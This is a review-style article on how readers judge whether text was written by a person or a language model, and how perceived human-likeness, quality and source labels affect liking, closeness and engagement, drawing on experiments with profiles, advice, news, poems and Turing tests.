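# Perceived human-likeness of language-model text and its effect on liking and engagement

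## Source, human-likeness, quality and engagement as separate measures

Large language models now write chatbot answers, product descriptions, emails and even messages between friends. Readers form one impression of how human such text seems and another of how good it is. Researchers in psychology, communication and human–computer interaction study how those impressions arise and how they affect liking, closeness and the wish to keep reading or talking. A recurring claim is that the apparent humanness of a text predicts engagement better than its true authorship does. The claim is hard to test as it stands, because researchers use the word "human" to describe a text's actual author, the author named on it, the author a reader has in mind and a way of writing.

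### One apology, four questions

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to imagine that they had organised a neighbourhood event with some help from a friend named John. In the scenario, the event drew harsh criticism at a community meeting, and John then sent a text message of three or four sentences apologising and taking the blame. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote the message. Some participants saw only the message, while others also saw a line stating that parts of it "were written with the help of AI".

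The *actual source* is whoever or whatever wrote the text, which was GPT-4 in every copy. The *stated source*, or label, is what the participants were told about its authorship. One version named John as the author, and the other said John had some AI help. A label can be false, and neither of these was quite true, since GPT-4 wrote the whole text. The *perceived source* is whoever the reader believes wrote it. *Perceived human-likeness* is a rating of how human, natural or lifelike the text or its author seems, and a reader can give a high rating while knowing that a model wrote the text.

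The answers can combine in many ways. These five cases are imaginary, and the first four involve the same few sentences.

| Case | Actual source | Stated source | Perceived source | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI label; the reader takes the message at face value | Model | John | John | High |
| No AI label; the reader thinks the polish gives a chatbot away | Model | John | Model | Low |
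| AI label; the reader believes it and still finds the wording warm | Model | John with AI help | John with AI help | High |
| AI label; the reader overlooks it | Model | John with AI help | John | High |
| John writes a stiff apology himself; the reader suspects a chatbot | John | John | Model | Low |

Experimenters cannot assume that participants notice or remember a source label. *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2025) describes a dating-profile experiment in which 192 of the 543 people recruited could not correctly say whether the researchers had matched them with a human or an AI. Omitting the label also creates a condition in its own right. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) presented the same email in four ways: as the sender's own work, as the work of an AI, with a warning that its origin was uncertain, and with no mention of AI.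 Readers in the last group may trust the sender, suspect a chatbot or never think about the matter, and experimenters cannot tell which from the missing label alone.

Khadpe and colleagues also separate what readers think of a message from what they think of its sender. The AI label made senders seem less warm when they apologized or thanked the reader, but not when they bragged or blamed the reader. The researchers conclude that the label weakens a message as evidence about the sender, whether the message reflects well or badly on them. So a reader can find an apology well phrased and still give the sender less credit for it.

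### Quality, liking and engagement

*Perceived quality* is the reader's judgment of whether the text itself is clear, beautiful or useful. *Liking* is how much the reader enjoys the text or finds it appealing. A reader might think John's apology is very clearly written and dislike it for that reason. *Engagement* is what follows from reading. People may report that they feel close to an author, felt absorbed or would like to read more. Researchers can also observe how long a reply people write, how long they stay and whether they spend money.

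*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) measured quality, friendliness and behaviour separately in one experiment. In it, 56 students ranked twelve objects by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, discussed each object with a computer, and then ranked them again. The students rated the quality of the computer's information by its relevance, helpfulness and insight, and rated its friendliness in a separate question. The researchers measured behaviour by how far each student's final ranking had moved toward the computer's.

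Self-reports and behavioural measures both have weaknesses. People fill in questionnaires after the experience and may give the answer they think is respectable, a real concern when the question is whether they felt close to a chatbot. Behaviour is harder to fake. In *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots*, Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) give the example of a game-playing robot, where people who play longer are presumably having more fun. But they add that not every inner state shows in behaviour. With text, more time spent reading could equally mean that the text is confusing.

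### The usual instruments

The coarsest measure is a forced choice, in which readers say whether a human or an AI wrote a text. If half the texts come from each source, guessing gives 50 percent correct. The answer records which source a reader perceived but not how confident they were, so a reader who feels certain and one who picks at random can give the same answer.

A graded scale records how confident readers are about who wrote a text. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues, 2024), 428 people each read ten pieces of relationship advice and rated each from 1 ("definitely AI-generated") through 3 ("not sure") to 5 ("definitely human-written"). The researchers describe texts with higher scores as perceived as more human, although the question was about authorship. Judgments of authorship and human-likeness usually agree, but they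 diverge once a reader knows the source. Someone who has learned that GPT-4 wrote an apology should rate it 1, however warm it sounds.

Researchers often measure human-likeness itself with questionnaires borrowed from robotics. In the Godspeed questionnaires, by Bartneck and colleagues, people rate a robot from 1 to 5 between two opposed words. Four of the five pairs for human-likeness are machinelike–humanlike, artificial–lifelike, fake–natural and unconscious–conscious; the fifth, moving rigidly–moving elegantly, doesn't apply to text. A separate likeability questionnaire has pairs such as unfriendly–friendly and unpleasant–pleasant. Bartneck and colleagues advise using the scores only for comparison, such as between two designs, since nobody can establish how human a robot "really" is. They also expected that repeating a study after twenty years would give different results, because people's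 knowledge and expectations change.

In *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect*, Ho and MacDorman report that Godspeed scores for human-likeness, seeming alive and likeability correlated with one another at between .67 and .89 (1 would be a perfect correlation) when people rated robots and animated characters. They doubt that the questionnaires measure distinct things. If the same holds for text, some of the evidence that human-likeness predicts liking comes from measuring the same favourable opinion twice.

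The standard measure of closeness is the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, which Aron, Aron and Smollan introduced in 1992. It consists of seven pairs of circles that range from separate or barely touching to almost completely overlapping. One circle stands for the respondent and the other for another person, and the respondent picks the pair that best describes the relationship. *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships* (Gächter, Starmer and Tufano, 2015) tested the scale online with 772 American adults. They completed it in less than a minute, and their scores correlated at .85 with an index built from several closeness measures, including a 69-item questionnaire. Those participants were rating partners, friends and acquaintances, and it is less clear what a middling score means for the unseen author of a few paragraphs. Low scores are what one would expect for a stranger's text, but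 respondents are reluctant to choose them on the standard version. *Continuous inclusion of other in the self* addresses this problem with a finer, continuous version.

All of these instruments depend on a reader. *Human-like tone*, meaning wording typical of a particular person speaking rather than an impersonal source, is a property of the text that software can score without a reader.

### Experiments, effect sizes and mediators

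Suppose researchers collect apologies from people and from a model, and show each apology to some readers as a person's work and to others as an AI's. This is a *source-by-label experiment*. It has four groups, and invented average ratings of liking on a seven-point scale show what they are good for:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human wrote it | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Model wrote it | 5.2 | 4.6 |

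In each column, the model's apologies score 0.2 points higher than the human ones. In each row, the AI label lowers the score by 0.6 points. That drop, on identical text, is the *disclosure penalty*. An experimenter who compared only honestly labelled texts would have seen 5.0 for the human apologies and 4.6 for the model's, and concluded that people write more likeable apologies, which is false in this example. The full design can also show whether the label lowers scores more for one kind of text than for the other. Khadpe and colleagues varied only the label, while Kleinberg and colleagues varied the source and gave no label, so neither study could measure both effects.

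A difference of 0.6 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much ratings vary. *Cohen's d*, the most common effect size in this field, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically fall from their average. In the relationship-advice experiment, texts by people averaged 3.46 on the source scale and texts by GPT-4 averaged 2.75. The standard deviations were 0.89 and 0.85, which combine to about 0.87, so d = (3.46 − 2.75) / 0.87 = 0.82. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a large effect, the two sets of scores overlap a lot. If they follow bell curves, a randomly chosen human text outscores a randomly chosen GPT-4 text about 72 percent of the time.

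A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. A recent study, *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, varied how many human-like cues an openly labelled AI health adviser had. It treated social presence, the sense that someone is there and responding, as the mediator between the cues and trust. Multiplying the two steps gives the size of the effect through a mediator. If an AI label lowers liking by 0.5 points, and each point of liking goes with 0.6 points of closeness, then the label lowers closeness by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points through liking.

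The second number is the weak spot because researchers can assign labels at random but not liking. Readers who liked a text more may differ from the rest in other ways that also make them feel closer to its author. The calculation then attributes the effect of those differences to liking.

### Which way the causes might run

In the simplest causal account, a text's wording affects how human and how good it seems, both impressions affect liking, and liking leads people to feel close, reply at length or come back. The actual source affects readers only through the words, because they have no other contact with it. The same sentences under the same label would therefore affect a reader the same way whether a person or a model wrote them.

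A label separately changes who or what readers think wrote the text, provided that they notice and believe it, and that belief can then affect all the other measures. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant said that a text had seemed well written, but that learning of the AI "made it feel like it lacked a soul". The participant lowered the rating even though the text was unchanged. Another marked down the sincerity of an apology letter because its author had used AI, "even just a little". A label might also affect engagement without changing quality ratings or liking, for instance if someone enjoys a message but sees no point in answering a machine.

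Some of these effects plausibly run in both directions. Readers who think a text is poor may conclude that a machine wrote it, or that a human did because a machine would have done better. Believing that a machine wrote a text may also lower their opinion of its quality. Perceived human-likeness and liking can each increase the other. Engagement could also increase perceived human-likeness, since someone who confides in a chatbot for an hour has time to start treating it as a person. Two ratings may also correlate without either affecting the other. Some raters give high marks for everything, and people who dislike AI may give low ones, and either habit produces a correlation between ratings of human-likeness and closeness.

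A questionnaire that collects ratings of human-likeness and engagement after one reading can support the claim that human-likeness predicts engagement. Showing that it causes engagement requires an experiment that changes how human the text sounds while keeping its content and source label the same. This is difficult because rewriting a text to sound more human tends to change its quality too.

### Computers as social actors

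The theory that "computers are social actors" makes a definite prediction about labels. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and others argued that people apply social habits to machines even though they know they are dealing with machines. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) called this habit mindless because people apply social rules without considering whether they fit. In the best-known experiment, a computer tutored people and then praised its own teaching. Those who evaluated it on the same machine gave it 5.6 on average, while those who used an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to the tutor. In the desert task, students whose grade depended on the computer's performance as well as their own found its information better and friendlier and moved their rankings closer to its suggestions.

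The politeness result did not replicate on desktop computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, where the original had ten per group, and both groups rated the computer 5.7 (d = −0.03). Heyselaar suggests that only new technology triggers the social response, but grants that participants today might assume the two computers share data and so be polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* offers two reasons to expect the theory to hold for chatbots: they are still new, and they give far richer social cues than a desktop computer did. The effect should fade as chatbots become ordinary if it depends on novelty, but not if it depends on fluent language. Neither reason amounts to a test of the theory, and *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the original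 experiments used single sessions with simple, fixed programs, unlike chatbots that adapt to their users.

If the theory is right about language models, an AI label should change what readers say about authorship but have much less effect on their social responses, such as politeness or closeness. How much less depends on the version of the theory. Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation*, argued that people's dealings with computers and television are identical to real social relationships, in which case disclosing AI authorship should not reduce those responses at all. The politeness experiment supports a weaker claim. It compared one computer with another and had no human tutor, so people may be polite to machines and still be much more polite to each other. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the question more directly by giving everyone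 an identical interaction and telling some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. Researchers could easily do the same with language models by showing readers one text, varying the named author, and measuring whether closeness changes.

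## How readers decide whether a person or a model wrote a text

Readers who see no label must judge from the text alone. They notice some feature, such as a spelling mistake or a chatty tone, and take it as a sign of a person or of a model. The sign is valid if the feature is more common in writing from that source. If people and models wrote exactly alike, there would be no valid signs, and even a perfect reader could only guess. When valid signs do exist, readers can still go wrong by overlooking them or by drawing the wrong conclusion from a feature they notice.

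### Profiles for work, lodging and dating

The best-known step-by-step study of this process is *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023). They ran six experiments with 4,600 participants. They collected profiles written by Airbnb hosts, freelancers looking for work and users of the dating site OkCupid, then trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI models that predate ChatGPT, to write similar ones. Each profile was 30 to 90 words long. In the three main experiments, each participant read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them written by a model, and rated each on a scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written".

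Participants were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. Accuracy did not improve in the dating experiment when they were offered a $3 bonus for getting three quarters of the answers right, or in the freelancer experiment when they were told after every rating whether they had been correct. Participants agreed weakly, but more than chance would produce, on which profiles to suspect, so they must have shared some ideas about what AI writing looks like, even though those ideas didn't help them identify it.

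Halfway through the study, the researchers asked participants to explain one of their judgments. About 40 percent of the explanations concerned content. Participants took specific details about family or life experience as signs of a person, and generic or nonsensical statements as signs of an AI. Another 28 percent of explanations concerned grammar, and 24 percent concerned tone, with warmth seen as human and monotony as artificial. Participants disagreed about mistakes, which some attributed to a faulty machine and others to human error.

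People do not always know the reasons for their judgments, so Jakesch and colleagues also measured features of the texts. They fitted one statistical model to predict which profiles participants would suspect were AI-written, and another to predict which profiles actually were. A cue is valid if it has the same association in both models.

| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | Actually more common in profiles by |
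|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Conversational words | A person | People |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | People |
| Long words | AI | People |
| Rare two-word combinations | AI | People |
| Contractions | A person | AI |
| First-person pronouns | A person | Neither |
| Family words | A person | Neither |

Ordinary readers could spot the valid cues. The researchers had 1,300 other people mark profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking them who wrote the profiles. Classifying a profile as AI-written if at least one in three of these raters found it nonsensical or repetitive gave the right answer 58.8 percent of the time. Participants who were asked directly about authorship were right 51.7 percent of the time. They used the valid cues too, but also relied on misleading ones, which cancelled most of the benefit.

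If readers rely on these beliefs, text that fits them should pass as human whether a person or a model wrote it. Three validation experiments tested this with 600 new participants. The researchers had the models write many profiles, then used software trained on the earlier participants' judgments to select the 20 percent most likely to seem human. Participants judged 65.7 percent of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7 percent of the profiles that people had written. For selected freelancer profiles, the figure was 71 percent. One of these describes a mother of three and grandmother of two from Iowa who loves to make people laugh, but doesn't mention a trade. A real freelancer's profile from the same set lists nineteen years of journalism.

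This is better evidence than the table, because the researchers changed the text and readers' judgments changed with it. The comparison somewhat favors the models, though, because it used the most human-seeming fifth of their profiles but a random sample of the human ones. The most human-seeming fifth of the human profiles might also have scored well above 51.7 percent.

### Asking a model to sound human

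Later models can be instructed to seem human, which makes the laborious work of selecting from their output unnecessary. In their relationship-advice experiments, Kleinberg and colleagues told half of the human writers, and GPT-4 in half of the requests, that readers would judge whether an AI had written the advice and that the goal was to seem human. This instruction had no detectable effect on what people wrote (d = 0.10) but a very large effect on GPT-4's advice (d = 1.24). A randomly chosen human text outscored a randomly chosen GPT-4 text about 83 percent of the time without the instruction and 62 percent of the time with it.

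The instruction to "seem human" may have confused the human writers, so a later experiment told some writers to avoid sounding like a language model instead. Ratings of the text people wrote still did not change, and ratings of the models' text rose about as much as before.

Kleinberg and colleagues expected empathy to make advice seem human, and they tested the idea on 672 pieces of advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Advice written under the instruction to seem human averaged 3.04 on the five-point source scale, against 2.60 without it. Since 3 means "not sure", the instruction only moved the average rating from mild suspicion to indecision. Half of the prompts also told the model to show that it understood the friend's feelings, shared them and wanted to help. A separate group of readers confirmed that this advice came across as more empathic, but it averaged 2.62, against 3.02 for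 the rest, so the empathy made readers more inclined to suspect an AI.

The instruction mostly changed style. GPT-4 and GPT-4o replaced the greeting "dear friend" with "hey", used "yeah" and "lol" more, referred to themselves more often and chose shorter, more common words. The average commonness of a text's words would still have separated human from model advice almost perfectly, even when the model had been told to disguise itself. Readers made some use of this cue, rating texts with more common words as more human, but they relied on it only about half as much for texts written under the instruction. They made almost no use of spelling mistakes, although people made 0.77 per hundred words and the models 0.12.

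Long words were more common in the human-written texts in the profile experiments, but more common in the model's texts in the GPT-4 experiments. This is probably because Jakesch and colleagues had trained their models on thousands of real profiles, whereas GPT-4 wrote in its usual style. A reader who had learned from the profiles to treat long words as a sign of a human writer would have done badly on the GPT-4 texts.

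### Accuracy and the lean towards "human"

A single accuracy figure combines how well readers can tell human text from model text with how readily they answer "human" in general. Suppose four readers each judge 100 texts by people and 100 by a model.

| Reader | Human texts called human | Model texts called human | Correct out of 200 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 80 | 80 | 80 + 20 = 100 | 0 |
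| Suspicious | 20 | 20 | 80 + 20 = 100 | 0 |
| Trusting, with some skill | 80 | 60 | 80 + 40 = 120 | 0.59 |
| Skilled | 80 | 20 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 1.68 |

Neither the trusting reader nor the suspicious reader can tell the human texts from the model's. The trusting reader recognises 80 percent of the human texts but also mistakes 80 percent of the model's texts for human ones. The suspicious reader attributes most texts of both kinds to the model, and both readers have an accuracy of 50 percent.

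The last column gives *d′* ("d-prime"), the standard measure of how well readers discriminate, regardless of their general lean. It is the difference between the two rates after each is converted to a position on a bell curve. For the third reader, 80 percent corresponds to 0.84 and 60 percent to 0.25, so d′ = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. A d′ of zero means the reader cannot discriminate at all.

Participants in the study by Jakesch and colleagues leaned slightly towards trust, answering "likely" or "definitely" human in 53.8 percent of cases when half were actually human. This figure understates the lean a little, because the researchers counted "not sure" as suspicion. The lean was clearer in an online game described in *Who are you?* (2026), in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68 percent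 of games overall, but in only 60 percent of games against a bot. They therefore mistook 40 percent of the bots for people, and must have mistaken fewer than 32 percent of the people for bots.

Readers also differ in whether they lean towards judging a text as human or machine. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 people, who rated the source on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and used a separate slider for fake versus legitimate. Fragments from people and from six models received almost identical source scores (d = 0.04), and every model's average was close to the middle of the scale. The participants divided into "Skeptics", who gave low scores to everything, and "Believers", who gave high ones. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments, then fell after about 30, when tired participants increasingly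 answered "fake".

These results are weaker than the number of judgments suggests. About 98 percent of the fragments came from models, so very few texts represented human writing, and the models were old ones, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The imbalance also casts doubt on the finding that people who said they knew a lot about fake news judged the source more accurately (r = .35), because more suspicious people will look more accurate when nearly every text comes from a model. Consistent with this explanation, *Industrialized Deception* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that familiarity with fake news goes with higher suspicion but only negligibly with accuracy.

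### Practised readers

Some people are very good at telling whether a person or a model wrote a text, but others are not. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to read magazine and newspaper articles. Professional journalists had written half of the articles, and a model given the same headlines and subtitles had written the other half. Four of the nine readers never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing. These four flagged 57 percent of the AI articles and 52 percent of the human ones as AI-written, so they were right about 52 percent of the time. Their average confidence was still 4.0 out of 5.

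The other five regularly used language models for writing work such as editing. On the same 60 articles, they flagged 93 percent of the AI texts and about 4 percent of the human ones as AI-written. They then read 240 more articles, including some by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model released during the study. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

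Inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while experienced readers knew which particular words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Inexperienced readers also thought that correct grammar suggested a human author and that a neutral tone suggested a machine, so they mistook many journalists' articles for AI text. Experienced readers expected people to make more mistakes. They noticed lists that always had three items, vaguely optimistic endings, and quotations in which every expert sounded like the rest of the article. One also noticed recurring names, and almost two thirds of GPT-4o's articles contained an Emily or a Sarah.

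Cues that are usually reliable can still mislead readers. The five experienced readers sometimes mistook a journalist's article for AI writing because it contained "delve" or "crucial". One of them caught at least 87 percent of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds but only 17 percent of o1-pro's. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both often. When the researchers gave o1-pro a guidebook of the readers' cues and told it to avoid them, this reader caught none of its articles, while the other four still caught between 87 and 100 percent.

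The paper's title suggests that frequent ChatGPT use is enough to make someone good at detecting model-written text, which goes beyond the evidence. After the first expert did well, Russell and colleagues recruited ten more people who used language models frequently and had worked as editors or writers. The recruits took a five-question test on articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Five passed, and four of those then judged at least 54 of the 60 articles correctly. The researchers therefore selected the experts for skill as well as frequent use. Failing a hard five-question test is little evidence of how poorly someone detects model-written text, so it remains unclear how well a typical frequent user would do.

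Short training helps much less. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) reports that Clark and colleagues found in 2021 that untrained readers did no better than chance at identifying GPT-3 text, and that guidelines, annotated examples or side-by-side comparisons raised their accuracy only to 55 percent. Knowing a text's subject is different from knowing how a chatbot writes, and it does not seem to help much either. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a survey in which peer reviewers in human–computer interaction could not reliably tell whether a person or a model had written abstracts in their own field.

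### When readers can ask questions

In a conversation, the reader can ask questions to draw out cues. Alan Turing proposed a test of this kind in 1950. In its usual three-party form, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that interrogators picked three AI systems as the human at least half the time, so they did no better than chance and sometimes did worse. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* adds that the models passed in fifteen-minute conversations as well as five-minute ones.

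Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, note that the models passed only when researchers had given them elaborate instructions about what sort of person to imitate, and that the tests used English and participants in the United States. They expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because Finnish makes up much less of the training data and its spoken form differs markedly from the written one. They let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions, and it described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who uses incomplete sentences, forgets details, and avoids lists and constant friendly validation. They added only a requirement to match the length of the human's answer.

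The model passed, with 17 of 36 final verdicts right, 16 wrong and 3 too unsure to count either way. Because the sample is small, the true accuracy could still be about two in three, so the result rules out expert-level detection but little else.

The reasons judges gave after each answer are more informative than the score. Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 of these judgments by the kind of evidence the judge relied on.

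- In 73 cases judges looked for a self, with memories, tastes and feelings. Right answers exceeded wrong ones by 14 percentage points.
- In 58 cases they went by language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors. Wrong answers exceeded right ones by 35 points.
- In 24 cases they used what they knew, or thought they knew, about the abilities and habits of language models. Right answers exceeded wrong ones by 29 points, though with so few cases this could be luck.

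The remaining cases concerned physical surroundings or consistency with earlier answers, and neither made a clear difference.

Spoken-style Finnish caused most of the judges' errors. Judges cited it in 23 cases, always as a sign of a person, and were right in 2 of them. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer, which had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, said not to stress about what others think. The other recommended exercise, and buying Bitcoin on turning eighteen. The judge took the first for the person's because of its style, but the model had written it. Jakesch and colleagues found the same mistake with contractions, and one of the experienced readers of news articles also made it. Many people still assume that a machine writes formally, but a model with suitable instructions can write informally.

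### Why the results differ

Experience explains the largest gap, between the readers at chance and those who were almost always right. Several differences in design matter too.

Reported accuracy depends partly on whether researchers measure single readers or a panel. Kleinberg and colleagues averaged about three ratings for each text before comparing sources, and Russell and colleagues' most striking result comes from a vote among five people. Combining judgments cancels out individual errors, so both figures are higher than a typical member of the panel would reach alone.

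Accuracy also depends on whether readers judge one text at a time or compare two. A reader who knows that a person wrote exactly one of the two texts cannot favour the answer "human", and can draw evidence from both. But the advantage is modest. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, someone who is right 60 percent of the time on single texts would be right about 64 percent of the time on pairs.

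Longer texts are probably easier to judge only for readers who know what to look for. The profiles in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues had fewer than a hundred words, and the longer ones were no easier to judge. A 700-word news article is long enough to include invented experts and a hopeful ending. Experienced readers used both as clues, but inexperienced readers performed at chance on the same articles.

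Genre can make human and model texts much harder to tell apart, even when the task is otherwise similar. When Kleinberg and colleagues asked for a plain description of a friend's relationship instead of advice, and gave no instruction to seem human, a random human text outscored a random GPT-4 text only 60 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for advice. A description of given facts leaves less room for a personal style.

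The model also matters. The clearest evidence comes from *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), which repeated one experiment with two generations of models. People and models had answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. The models had not been told to imitate people, and the researchers kept only correct answers. Each of 3,824 readers then saw one human answer and one model answer to the same question. Half had to find the AI's answer and half the human's.

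| Model | Readers' task | d′ | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Find the AI's answer | 1.36 | 75% |
| GPT-4 | Find the human's answer | 1.10 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | Find the AI's answer | 0.77 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | Find the human's answer | 0.27 | 55% |

Readers did better when they were looking for the AI's answer than when they were looking for the person's, even though the two tasks are logically the same, since finding one answer identifies the other. Perhaps readers have a clearer picture of how a chatbot writes than of how people do.

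Readers were worse at telling AI answers from human ones with GPT-5 than with GPT-4, partly because GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones and partly because readers relied on an outdated cue. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's, so readers were right to treat length as a sign of AI. They kept doing so with GPT-5, whose answers were no longer than people's. The remaining differences were mainly denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, and most readers made little use of them. Frequent chatbot users did notice these differences when asked to find the AI's answer, and they were better at finding it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier on twelve such features. It identified the source 98 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5 percent for GPT-5, so the text still contained most of the information readers needed.

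## How perceived quality changes the guess about who wrote it

Readers guess who wrote a text from signs such as slang or length, but they can also use their overall opinion of how good it is. That opinion can lead them to guess either a person or a machine. Someone who finds a poem moving may conclude that a person must have written it, while a teacher who finds an essay suspiciously well organised may conclude that a chatbot did.

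Both conclusions follow from the same reasoning, applied to different expectations. To use invented figures, suppose a reader initially thinks a poem is equally likely to come from a person or a model, and expects 60 percent of human poems to be good but only 30 percent of a model's. A good poem should then seem twice as likely to be a person's as a model's, a probability of about 67 percent. If the same reader also starts from even odds for short essays on ethics, but expects 40 percent of students' essays and 80 percent of models' essays to be good, a good essay should seem twice as likely to be a model's. The reasoning is sound in both cases, but it leads to wrong guesses if the expectations are wrong.

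### Fluency and the halo effect

*Processing fluency* is how easily a reader takes in a text. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, summarise earlier research showing that people judge easier text as more credible and of higher quality, regardless of its content. Readers may therefore judge a model's text as more credible and of higher quality because its sentences are short and plain.

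In the *halo effect*, one good impression raises a person's other ratings. A reader who enjoys a poem's rhythm might also call it profound, and might guess that a human wrote it if they think of human writing as better. Believing that a human wrote a text can also raise a reader's opinion of it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose between passages by GPT-4 and by the French writer Raymond Queneau, and they chose GPT-4's more often when the labels were swapped so that its passages were credited to Queneau.

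### Why readers mistook ChatGPT's poems for human ones

The best-known case of readers inferring a human author from quality is a pair of experiments in *Scientific Reports*. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) collected fifty poems by ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, T. S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath. They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five per poet instead of picking the best.

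In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five real poems by one poet and five AI imitations, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each poem. Of the 16,340 judgements, 46.6 percent were correct, which is slightly but reliably worse than chance, because readers attributed the imitations to a person more often than the real poems. The five poems that readers least often called human were all by human poets.

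In the second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems, five by AI and five by humans, on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. The AI poems scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale of overall quality (d = 0.67), and each of them scored higher than every human poem. Originality was the only quality on which the AI poems did not score clearly higher.

About a third of these participants were told nothing about authorship and guessed it after rating each poem. They too were more likely to judge a poem human-written if it was by AI. When Porter and Machery added the ratings to their statistical model, to compare poems that readers had rated equally, this difference disappeared. The best predictor of a "human" guess was how well a poem seemed to convey its images, mood and theme.

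Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI poems more because they found them easier to understand. Since readers expected to prefer human poetry, they took their enjoyment as evidence of a human author. The explanations readers gave in the first experiment fit this account. They used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI ones. The human poems can be hard to follow. One in the second experiment was Eliot's satire of a defunct Boston newspaper, which compares the paper's readers to a field of corn and mentions a seventeenth-century French moralist.

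It is plausible that perceived quality influenced readers' guesses about authorship, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that readers guessed badly. The analysis that removed the AI poems' advantage was exploratory and covered only ten poems. Nobody varied a poem's quality while holding everything else constant, so some readers may have suspected a machine first and given low ratings as a result. The 14 ratings also correlated with one another at .77 on average, as they would if a reader's overall impression of a poem influenced every rating (a halo effect). This correlation makes it difficult to tell which quality affected the guesses.

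The poems themselves were not hard to tell apart. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule is right about 88 percent of the time, and five of the six human poems it gets wrong are Shakespeare sonnets. There was some sign that readers took rhyme as evidence of a human author, although 89 percent of the AI poems rhymed throughout and only 40 percent of the human ones did. Davis also suspects that more accessible poets, such as Kipling or Frost, would have done better against ChatGPT.

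A Czech experiment with a later model had a similar outcome. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) cut existing poems off at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza. They showed 126 Czech speakers a mix of these stanzas and the originals. Participants identified the source correctly 45.8 percent of the time. On a liking scale from 0 to 4, they gave an average of 2.3 to stanzas they attributed to a person and 1.0 to those they attributed to an AI. But the stanzas the AI had actually written scored 2.0, compared with 1.4 for the human ones.

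Accuracy was lowest where the model's writing was easiest to follow. For contemporary verse, readers thought the AI's stanzas made much more sense than the poets' own, and they identified the author correctly only 40 percent of the time. For nonsense verse, readers thought both made about equally little sense, and accuracy was 51 percent. This fits Porter and Machery's explanation, but Marklová and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether disliking a stanza made people suspect an AI or the reverse.

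### Unlearning the assumption that easy text is human

If readers think a person wrote a text because it is easy to read, showing them that they are wrong should weaken that inference. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested this with 254 Czech speakers in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, published in *PLOS One*. They took texts of many kinds, from fiction to blogs, and had GPT-4o continue each from its first 500 words. Participants saw 17 pairs of passages, each about a hundred words long, with one from the original text and one from GPT-4o's continuation. For each pair, they chose the passage that was easier to read, then the one they thought a person had written. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to learn the right answer after every pair.

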